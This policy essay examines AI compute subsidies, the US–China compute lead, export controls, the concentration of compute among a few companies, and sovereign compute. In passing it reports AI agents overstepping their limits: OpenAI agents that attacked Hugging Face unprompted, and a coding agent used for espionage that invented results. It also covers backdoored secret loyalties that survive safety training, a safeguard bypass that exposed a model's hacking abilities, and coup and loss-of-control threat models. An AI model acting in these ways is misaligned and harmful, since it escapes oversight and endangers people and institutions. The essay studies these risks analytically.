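In the price model, a state-backed programme for one company is safest if it is so generous that the other companies stop competing. That isn't realistic at the frontier, where a government could pay for another site the size of Abilene and Google and Anthropic still wouldn't give up. The subsidy would be moderate, and the model's results are least reassuring for moderate subsidies. If a government did drive everyone else out, the remaining company would have enormous power, a danger the model leaves out.

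A programme that turned a lagging national champion into a serious competitor would add a player to the race. That could raise the risk even if the new company were as careful as the others. South Korea's support for SK Telecom's model, however, is unlikely to worry the leaders much, since the group used a tiny fraction of their compute.

Support for many companies works more like a general price cut. The new American permitting law should make data centres cheaper for every large developer, so its effect on safety depends mainly on whether θ is above the threshold. It may also help new companies join the race. India's chip subsidy also lowers prices for many users, but most of the start-ups and students who use it aren't competing to build the most powerful AI, so the racing model mostly doesn't apply to them.

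UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists behind the critical-number model work, suggests that a government could limit the number of competitors and then give those that remain enough resources for both safety and capability. The government could also fund a public project that puts safety ahead of speed, which in the economists' model may encourage private companies to be more cautious. Public supercomputers such as Isambard-AI are far too small for this, since a project that couldn't plausibly reach AGI would give the leading companies little reason to change their behaviour.

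Governments could instead attach conditions to cheap compute. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts that give developers a discount in return for a promised level of safety. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how this might work. If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the risk falls from 75% to 54%. The risk would fall further if the labs didn't respond by also putting more into capability research.

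That response is probably exaggerated. Customers bring in no revenue in the model, so the labs stop serving them to free up chips for the race, which no real company could afford to do. But a subsidy contract that covers only safety spending would still leave a developer free to use the rest of its cheap compute to go faster. In the model, a limit on capability research that all the labs accept cuts the risk to 6%, even though safety spending stays at 5%. If only one lab accepts the limit, its rivals slow down a little and the risk is still 57%. A government that wanted to use subsidies to impose such a limit would therefore need every leading developer to accept the terms.

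## Whether a national lead in compute buys time for safety

The players in a racing model are usually interchangeable, but governments care a great deal about who is in second place. American officials and several AI companies want democracies to build the most powerful AI first. Many of them also argue that a country comfortably ahead of China can slow down when a system looks dangerous without losing its lead. By this argument, a large American compute programme could make the world safer even though it speeds up AI, because compute keeps America ahead.

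### The case for staying ahead

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, argues that a tighter race puts more pressure on democracies to cut corners on safety. It calls for democracies to hold a clear lead, though not a monopoly. It also predicts more catastrophic accidents if authoritarian states lead, because officials there tend to hide failures and suppress dissent. It cites the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and the destruction of the Aral Sea as examples.

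In their view, governments can influence compute more easily than any other ingredient of AI. Officials can track chips in a way they can't track data, and a data centre is useful as soon as it opens, while training scientists takes years.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes a similar case. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tighten chip export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models. If Chinese developers are close behind, it expects developers to release models with less testing and governments to hesitate before regulating them. Anthropic competes with these Chinese developers and would profit from the policies it recommends, though that doesn't make its reasoning wrong.

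### A large gap in chips and a small gap in models

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) found that it has roughly 7% of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Per unit of compute, Horinger cost about 2.6 times as much as the finished Abilene campus, and its equipment needs about 2.6 times as much power.

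One site is a poor measure of a country, however. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about eight times what Horinger holds and roughly a third of the country's total. The true number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A more useful comparison is between the companies at the frontier. The top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad, according to an estimate from the think tank IFP in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

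The gap between models is much smaller. Based on public release dates, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. ChinaTalk would add about two months, because American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while and Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

### How sixteen times the compute becomes seven months

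Each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so even a large ratio translates into a fairly short time. Suppose, as in the earlier example of a two-year halt, that effective compute at the frontier grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same algorithms and a constant fraction of the leader's compute would then trail by

lead in months = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(12)

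A ratio of 16 gives about 13 months. IFP also estimates about 13 months, based on how capabilities have grown with compute.

| Case | American developers' advantage | Lead, before any copying |
|---|---|---|
| Today's ratio | 16 times | 13 months |
| American developers give up half their compute | 8 times | 10 months |
| Chinese developers lose a third of theirs | 24 times | 15 months |
| Chinese developers lose half of theirs | 32 times | 17 months |

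Copying probably explains most of the difference between 13 months and seven. IFP estimates that distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) recovers about 6.5 months for Chinese developers. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following the leader is somewhat larger. A company a few months behind can also buy the same training data and exercises for less, and learn which research ideas worked without paying for the ones that failed.

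A shortage of chips also doesn't stop a company from training one good model. Even Horinger, running at a fifth of its peak speed, could do 10^26 operations in about five weeks, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer than that. The shortage does more to limit a company's experiments, the number of customers it can serve and the number of AI agents it can use for research. Anthropic therefore expects the compute advantage to matter more as AI does more of the research, which seems right if agents still need large experiments to make progress.

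The gap could also grow if copying gets harder. Anthropic has early evidence that its new defences, such as hiding its models' full reasoning, have cut the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%. But it expects attackers to find ways around these defences, and a customer who uses Claude for programming can still see the code it writes and many of the actions it takes. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American work at all, and even that gap would only reach the lower end of Anthropic's target.

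### Spending the lead

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it by slowing down. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei accepts this and says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. If China keeps going at full speed, a six-week delay uses up about 23% of a six-month lead or 12% of a one-year lead. A country can't keep delaying every few months unless it uses its extra chips to rebuild the lead in between.

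ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would shorten the American lead by less than this suggests, because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, their Chinese rivals would have to wait six months longer to copy it. Limits on American compute would shorten the lead but probably not eliminate it. In the table, giving up half the compute shortens the lead by about three months.

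That is a good reason to think the United States could slow down somewhat on its own. But the estimates of how much China gains from copying are based on little evidence, and the table leaves out any advantage from AI agents doing research. Holding back releases also does little to reduce dangers that arise inside the company, and would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

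A bigger problem is that no one has said how much of a lead is enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be and getting no clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". By that reasoning, the US would never have time to spare for safety.

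Qian expects the same anxiety to persist even with a longer lead. Americans who accept that Chinese models are behind still point to China's electricity supply, its engineers or its data as reasons not to slow down. Qian considers these advantages mostly irrelevant to frontier AI over the period that matters, since extra electricity can't replace missing chips. But if officials find these arguments convincing, a 12-month lead could produce no more caution than a seven-month lead does now.

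A government could deal with this by deciding in advance how large a lead it needs and what its developers must do with any lead beyond that. *America's AI Action Plan* does neither, and its goal of dominance sets no limit on how large a lead to seek.

### Would a democratic lead mean fewer accidents?

There is some evidence that Chinese companies are less careful. Anthropic says that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any results from safety evaluations as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

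This is a large difference, but it concerns misuse. Whether a developer loses control of its AI depends more on how it trains and supervises models internally, which outsiders rarely see in either country. The best-documented accident is OpenAI's, but a Chinese company might have had a similar one without disclosing it, so we can't tell from the public record which country has had more.

That secrecy supports part of Carnegie's argument. OpenAI let outsiders investigate its accident, and other companies could learn from what they found. This openness makes a second accident less likely but does little to prevent the first, especially if companies are in a hurry.

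The case for a democratic lead is stronger for abuse of power. Authoritarian rulers have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else, and some of those people may refuse. AI could do much of that work instead. This is a serious reason to prefer that China not lead, even for someone who thinks American and Chinese companies are equally likely to have an accident.

### What faster grid connections would do

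The Carnegie paper's main economic finding is that how soon a data centre can start running ("time to power") matters more than electricity prices or tax breaks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt site in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany.

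They therefore advise governments to shorten permit and grid queues rather than subsidise power. That is sensible advice for a country that wants data centres, but it has little bearing on the lead over China, which isn't one of the ten countries in the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues themselves say China has more than enough power and land for every chip it can plausibly make.

Faster grid connections in Texas would extend the American lead by putting more American chips to work sooner, but would also bring the next generation of models closer. The Carnegie paper recommends a shift in relative progress rather than faster building overall, but its proposals for faster permits could easily produce both. The exception is when chip factories are the main bottleneck, because faster grid connections in Germany, for example, would then mostly attract chips that would otherwise have gone to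 another country.

### Holding the lead with export controls

Chip export controls can preserve a country's lead by slowing its follower, even if the leader builds nothing extra. The American controls cover both advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them. Testifying to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and machines the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

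The controls work partly by limiting China's access to memory. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of very fast memory beside the processor, and China can't yet make enough of it. Epoch AI estimates that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, and that it would reach only about 11% even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China produced that year.

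Relaxing the controls could change this quickly. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a US sale of three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026. That would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would more than double the roughly two million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's figures imply China had at the end of 2025.

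Trump has been open to selling H200 chips, but Beijing has avoided them to develop its own industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips remotely from data centres in Southeast Asia. Stricter enforcement of export controls is risky because China could restrict exports of the rare earths that American weapons makers need, and American data centres use many Chinese components.

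Enforcement would also gain less time than people might expect. Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute. If Chinese AI developers lost a third of their compute, the table suggests they would fall about two months further behind. IFP estimates that ending distillation would gain about six and a half months. Keeping chips out could matter more over several years, however, as companies use more compute for AI research.

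Some critics reject the whole approach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum view that whichever country first reaches something like AGI wins. Others worry that export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry faster. Anthropic correctly replies that Beijing was spending heavily on chips years before the controls. But Beijing's reluctance to buy H200s suggests that American policy has strengthened its desire for independence.

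Export controls are a safer way to protect a lead than building faster, because they don't require the leader to speed up. But they don't necessarily reduce the world's total compute. While demand for chips exceeds supply, Nvidia can sell American companies the chips it can't sell in China.

### When a lead looks like a threat

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States achieved an overwhelming advantage. Katzke and Futerman (2025) give a worrying answer in *The Manhattan Trap*, which argues that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. Governments would race mainly because they believe superintelligence would give them decisive military power. But if that is true, a government's rival has every reason to stop it, by force if necessary. Katzke and Futerman add that such a powerful system might escape its makers' control or help the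 people in charge of it overturn democracy at home. They conclude that both countries would do better to cooperate.

Supporters of a lead can reply that they want a margin for safety, not decisive power. This is fair for the Carnegie paper, which explicitly rejects a monopoly, but not for an American strategy that calls for "unchallenged" dominance. China also can't easily tell whether its rival wants a margin or a monopoly. If AI begins to improve itself rapidly, even a 12-month lead might become decisive.

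In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety (CAIS) founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI turn this fear into a theory of deterrence. They expect a state that seeks AI dominance to provoke sabotage from its rivals, ranging from cyberattacks on training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They argue that this threat should discourage any country from trying. *Eric Schmidt argues against a Manhattan Project for AGI* describes their warning that an American crash programme could bring Chinese retaliation and make the world less stable.

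The three still want the United States to compete. CAIS lists competitiveness as one of the strategy's pillars and recommends strong export controls and technology that verifies where advanced chips are. On this view, a modest lead is useful, but pushing for too large a lead invites an attack.

Deterrence of this kind would be much less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable, while a dangerous advance in AI might look like routine software development. Neither country knows how much progress would provoke the other. Bombing a data centre would achieve little if the breakthrough was a better algorithm that the developer could run somewhere else. A mistaken attack could also start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could answer that even an uncertain threat makes governments more cautious, but the threat could also make governments hide their work, which would make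 mistakes more likely.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

When Amodei called for slower progress in September, he wanted to keep the export controls to maintain a lead while seeking an agreement with China that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that he compared this limit to the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and considered it barely possible.

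Both governments reacted badly. Trump called efforts to slow AI down part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's foreign ministry accused Amodei of fearmongering. An editorial in the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because it proposed measures against China. (Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* wrongly credits the phrase to President Xi Jinping.)

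The Chinese reaction shows that measures to protect a lead also make an agreement harder to reach. Anthropic believes talks are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. A large lead could instead make success less likely, because a country that is far behind has good reason to suspect that a joint slowdown would keep it there.

The two governments did hold talks in September, however. Beforehand, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged them to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of AI development. The talks produced a more modest result, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Axios reported that the governments had also agreed to a regular dialogue on AI.

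Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the meeting.

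None of these announcements limits how fast either country develops AI. An agreement that did would need a way to catch cheating, and AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes sending human auditors into each country's leading AI companies. The hotline requires far less trust and could still prevent a disaster. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing could easily have mistaken the accident for an American attack.

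## Who controls the compute, and what power that gives them

The case for a democratic lead assumes that nobody in the leading country will abuse the compute behind that lead. How safe that assumption is depends partly on how many people and organisations control the chips. A company can control chips by owning or renting them, and a government can control them through legal authority over the owner, the user or the site.

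Three parties have different kinds of control over Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic rents. xAI, now part of SpaceX, owns the chips, Anthropic decides what runs on them, and the US government can regulate both companies.

### Owners and tenants

Five American hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

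The companies that train the most capable models use much less. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute running at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's September estimates cover five developers separately. The table shows each developer's share, calculated by dividing the median estimate by the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the time.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used, December 2025 | Share of running compute |
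|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% to 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% to 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% to 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% to 8% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 4% to 5% |
| All five | 6.13 million | 38% to 51% |

The individual estimates are uncertain, but no developer was close to having a majority. DeepMind could have had anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

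OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they use. OpenAI mostly rents on long contracts, so it can count on the same chips for years, but the companies that own the chips still have some power over it. Some of these owners are also competitors. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic that its own AI lab, DeepMind, could otherwise use.

A developer's models also run on compute that the developer doesn't control. When Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud, OpenAI may not be able to move the chips running those models to research. Epoch AI says that counting or excluding such compute could change its compute estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by 10% to 25%.

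Chip supply is more concentrated than either ownership or use. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

### Why location gives a different answer

何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from Epoch AI's data that the share of new AI compute located in the United States rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The 72% average since 2022 and the hyperscalers' 71% cover different sets of chips, because hyperscalers have data centres abroad and other companies, such as SpaceX, own chips in the United States.

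A chip's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can use many large systems over the internet from another country (*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025).

China's share of AI compute depends on how it is measured. Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled chips or chips they rent abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling would add about three percentage points. About 10% of the compute added since 2022 is located in China. Measured in gigawatts, China's share is higher, at 11.5%, because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work, as Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* explains. China has about 18% of the chips, but many are weaker models.

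None of these figures measures how much compute Chinese companies use. 世界新聞網's *「晶片戰爭」作者：AI供應鏈是美中下一個戰場* cites an estimate that more than half of that compute may come from smuggled chips and data centres abroad.

The amount of compute located in China is the best guide to what Beijing could rely on in a crisis, since a government can protect or seize chips on its own soil however they got there. The amount Chinese developers use is a better guide to what they can build today, but it is much harder to estimate.

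### Could two companies end up with most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's May estimate, and were growing faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. Suppose the top two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. After t years their share is

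share = 20% × (4/3)^t

That gives 27% after one year, 47% after three and 84% after five.

Epoch AI calls the example naive, and more recent growth figures make the outcome look less certain. Josh You writes in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect guide to the amount of compute because chips get cheaper over time, but rental prices rose by about 30% in early 2026.

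World compute may also be growing more slowly than the example assumes. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports growth of about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth over one recent year at only 2.6-fold. The lower figure is probably the better guide to the next few years, because the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024 (You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*), and total compute can't grow at a faster rate than sales for long.

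| Yearly growth of the top two | Yearly growth of the world | Share after three years | Share after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | 47% | 84% |
| 4 times | 2.6 times | 73% | Impossible (over 100%) |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 31% | 41% |
| 3 times | 3.3 times | 15% | 12% |

Small differences in growth rates therefore determine whether two companies dominate or lose share. In the second row, they would absorb everyone else's compute in less than four years.

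Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects concentration even sooner. He forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028, according to 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*. By the end of 2027, he expects them to be taking half of all new capacity, and new chips to do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, which would quickly make older chips matter less. But taking half of new capacity can't give the two companies a majority if they start with less than half of the total, so the forecast requires them to take well over half of new capacity in 2028.

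Several things could stop two tenants from reaching 80% of the world's compute. In Epoch AI's example, everyone else's compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only about 1.3-fold in the fifth. For that to happen, cloud companies would have to turn away many other customers, some of whom would offer more money to stay. Google and Meta also own about a third of the world's compute, and if they kept it all for themselves, no pair of tenants could reach 80%.

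Funding could also run short. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on property and equipment than their operations bring in, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), so construction increasingly depends on outside investors. Customers could switch to open-weight models, which any cloud company can run. Governments could use competition law to block exclusive chip deals, though that is harder if they see the largest companies as national champions.

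### From chips to power

Whoever controls enough compute can influence who gets to train a frontier model. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), developing one now costs billions of dollars, only five companies have been able to spend that much, and three of them have little to show for it. A large stock of chips lets a company compete, but to succeed it also needs good researchers and a functioning organisation.

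Governments can also decide who trains AI models. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given eighteen close allies preferential access to American chips, given countries under arms embargoes almost none, and limited how much compute all other countries could import. The Trump administration dropped the rule before its main obligations took effect.

Companies that control scarce compute also have power over its price. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of its larger neighbour, which may be well above the usual rate. Small companies and universities can't match such offers.

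Competition has so far limited this power for ordinary uses of AI. The price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, according to figures in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). But a company can charge much more for an ability that only its own model has.

Some of those abilities are valuable for more than making money. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that a preview of Mythos, Anthropic's most advanced model, independently found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Someone with sole access to such a model could break into systems worldwide before their owners fixed the vulnerabilities. With more compute, they could run more copies of the model and attack more systems at once.

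Holding back a model that can find software flaws can be the responsible choice, because it gives software makers time to fix them. But it also leaves a few people with a weapon that nobody else has, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is doing this for safety or for advantage.

### Rulers who no longer need people

Even an elected leader who wanted to seize power would need help from people who might refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove the need for their help, allowing a very small group, or just one person, to take over even an established democracy.

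They describe three ways this could happen. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey that leader rather than the law. The head of an AI company could secretly train models to be loyal to them, and the models could pass every security test before the army put them in its robots. Or a few people could keep to themselves AI systems with superhuman abilities in hacking, weapons design, planning and persuasion, and use them to gain power step by step.

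Concentrated compute makes exclusive abilities more likely, since rivals without enough chips can't catch up quickly. It also makes secret loyalties more dangerous, because one compromised developer could supply most of a country's AI. However, a leader who wants to replace officials with AI needs only enough compute to do those officials' work, not a large share of the world's supply. A modest national data centre might eventually be enough.

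AI has already replaced some of the people a state once needed for espionage. In 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent to spy on about 30 organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in at only a few points. But it exaggerated and invented results, so people had to check them. The group was renting the model from Anthropic, which noticed the attack and reported it. If a government ran its own model on its own chips, there would be no outside supplier to notice and report an attack.

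A coup is much harder than a hacking campaign. Today's AI can't patrol a capital city, and people would have to hand it a lot of authority before a leader could do without them. An aspiring dictator would also have trouble trusting the AI. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, and a plotter's agents might be just as unreliable.

The threat of secret loyalties is easier to take seriously now that researchers have built simple versions of them. In Canale's experiments, trainers who didn't know what triggered a hidden behaviour usually failed to remove it. These behaviours were much simpler than the loyalty a model would need to carry out a coup, but the results suggest that ordinary safety training might not remove such a loyalty either.

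Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to train models to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share the models' most powerful abilities with several independent parties. They also advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Governments can only do this if there is more than one good supplier, which is a strong reason to worry about the most extreme outcomes in the growth table.

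### How Washington switched off two models

Owning or renting chips gives a company little protection from its own government, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic showed. In a letter of 12 June, the Commerce Department required licences for foreign users of the Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even foreigners working legally in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

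The reported trigger was a way to bypass safeguards and access the models' full hacking abilities. On 26 June, the department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, the more specialised model. Mythos was otherwise open only to approved American institutions. Fable returned to users abroad on 1 July with stricter safeguards.

The department cut off access to the models without seizing any chips. Its order bound the models' supplier, so customers who used them through Amazon or another large cloud company lost access too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that lawyers saw the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model, rather than against shipments of chips or copies of model weights. The department published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Other leading developers have since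 reportedly agreed to let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems.

The order may well have prevented some cyberattacks. But it also left one of the world's most capable hacking tools with users the US government had approved, so it reduced the risk of misuse partly by concentrating power.

On 19 November, a new rule extended the administration's controls to chips already abroad. It aims to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting the chips in other countries, according to the department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026). The rule mainly concerns companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo.

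A data centre anywhere in the world now needs American permission to provide such a company with more than a set amount of compute from covered chips. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At a fifth of their peak speed, that many chips would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough compute to serve some customers, but not to train a frontier model at one site. It could try spreading its work over several data centres, but if they are linked, the limit applies to their combined compute.

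The licence requirement can also apply long after a sale. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign operator needs a licence when it starts renting existing chips to a restricted customer. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get one.

American authority over these chips is less secure than the rule suggests. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its export rules. It had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over such sales, apparently because it thought existing law was insufficient, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A court could also find existing law insufficient. Enforcement also depends on foreign operators finding out who ultimately owns their customers and reporting it honestly.

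### Does sovereign compute spread power?

Many governments have reacted to this dependence by seeking compute at home. In June, the French president warned that Europeans couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. But a foreign government may still have authority over a data centre on a country's own soil.

International law generally lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and, to some extent, what its own companies do abroad. A data centre in Chile with an American operator can therefore be subject to both Chilean and American law. To find out how common this is, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned projects, worth about $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States.

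| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies | 8% | 5% | About 0% |
| Companies from the host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of these projects, but they run the expensive ones. In 26 countries, all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an American or Chinese operator went to American operators. In eight others, mostly in Africa and South Asia, it all went to Chinese operators.

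These numbers are rough because the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, China publishes little about its projects, and investment is only a proxy for compute. The unidentified operators create the most uncertainty. The American share of investment is 48% if none of them is American and 84% if all of them are. Even the lower figure means nearly half of the money went into data centres that the US government could try to regulate through their operators.

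A legal claim doesn't guarantee control, however. Richardson and colleagues stress that the result depends on whether the company cooperates, which treaty terms apply and which government can enforce its will. Police in the host country can enter the building, while the American government has to work through the company's headquarters.

Foreign dependence goes beyond operators. Woodward and Rogoyski reviewed six sovereign programmes in August 2026 and found that all still relied on other countries. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on working with China. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN is taking a similar approach. The European Union would still import the chips for its gigafactories, and India relies on foreign chips and capital. Even the United States and China need foreign technology, including advanced chipmaking machines.

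The November rule could deepen this dependence. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exclusion for qualifying buyers with American headquarters. In those five countries, a qualifying American operator can get chips more easily than a local one.

Sovereign compute still helps a country, because a cutoff wouldn't have to stop everything at once. A government running an open-weight model on its own chips could have kept working through the events of June. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that this would cost a small state tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars. They advise governments to keep their own copies of model weights, since Washington has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open models as well.

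A country with enough compute might also gain bargaining power. Europe 2031, a scenario project, suggests that foreign governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that hosts a meaningful share of the world's chips. It estimates Europe's share at about 5% and describes a scenario in which Europe raises it to 15% by 2031. It projects that most of the gain would come from the American share rather than from extra chips, because chip factories are already close to their limit.

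This is plausible if Europe could keep the data centres running during a dispute. But American companies might own many of them, and the chips would get old. A threat to take over a data centre becomes weaker each year if its owner can refuse to send new hardware.

Satellite navigation is an encouraging precedent. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others in a crisis, so Europe built Galileo, and Russia and China built their own systems. Those projects cost tens of billions of dollars in total and gave each government independence from GPS. But a navigation system stays useful for many years, whereas a country trying to stay near the AI frontier has to keep buying chips.

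Sovereign compute may shift power from the US government to another government without spreading it within that country. That depends on whether courts, opposition parties, universities and local companies can use or inspect the compute.

### Few hands or many

Frontier developers are easier to monitor and coordinate when there are fewer of them. Five chief executives can meet in one room, and a small team of inspectors could know each company well. In Gan's racing model, the risk of catastrophe rose with each additional lab. Having fewer developers also means there are fewer places where someone could misuse an exceptionally dangerous model.

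When there are several AI developers, they can check one another. A rival can expose a company's mistakes, employ people who quit in protest and serve customers the company has cut off. If only one developer remained, a government would have no other supplier, and staff with doubts would have nowhere else to do the same work.

Gomes argues that restricting access to models can also push people towards unmonitored sources. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% said they suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips in under a year.

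This evidence shows that people evade the restrictions, but not that the restrictions make things worse. Despite large-scale smuggling, China has only a small share of the world's compute. Gomes also accepts that open weights, which give poorer countries some independence, let anyone remove a model's safeguards, and proposes controls built into the chips instead.

The right number of developers depends on which harm seems worst. Having fewer developers is usually better for preventing misuse, at least of the most dangerous models, while having more is better for preventing abuse of power. A small group reduces the risk of losing control of AI if its members agree to slow down, but two companies racing each other could still be very dangerous.

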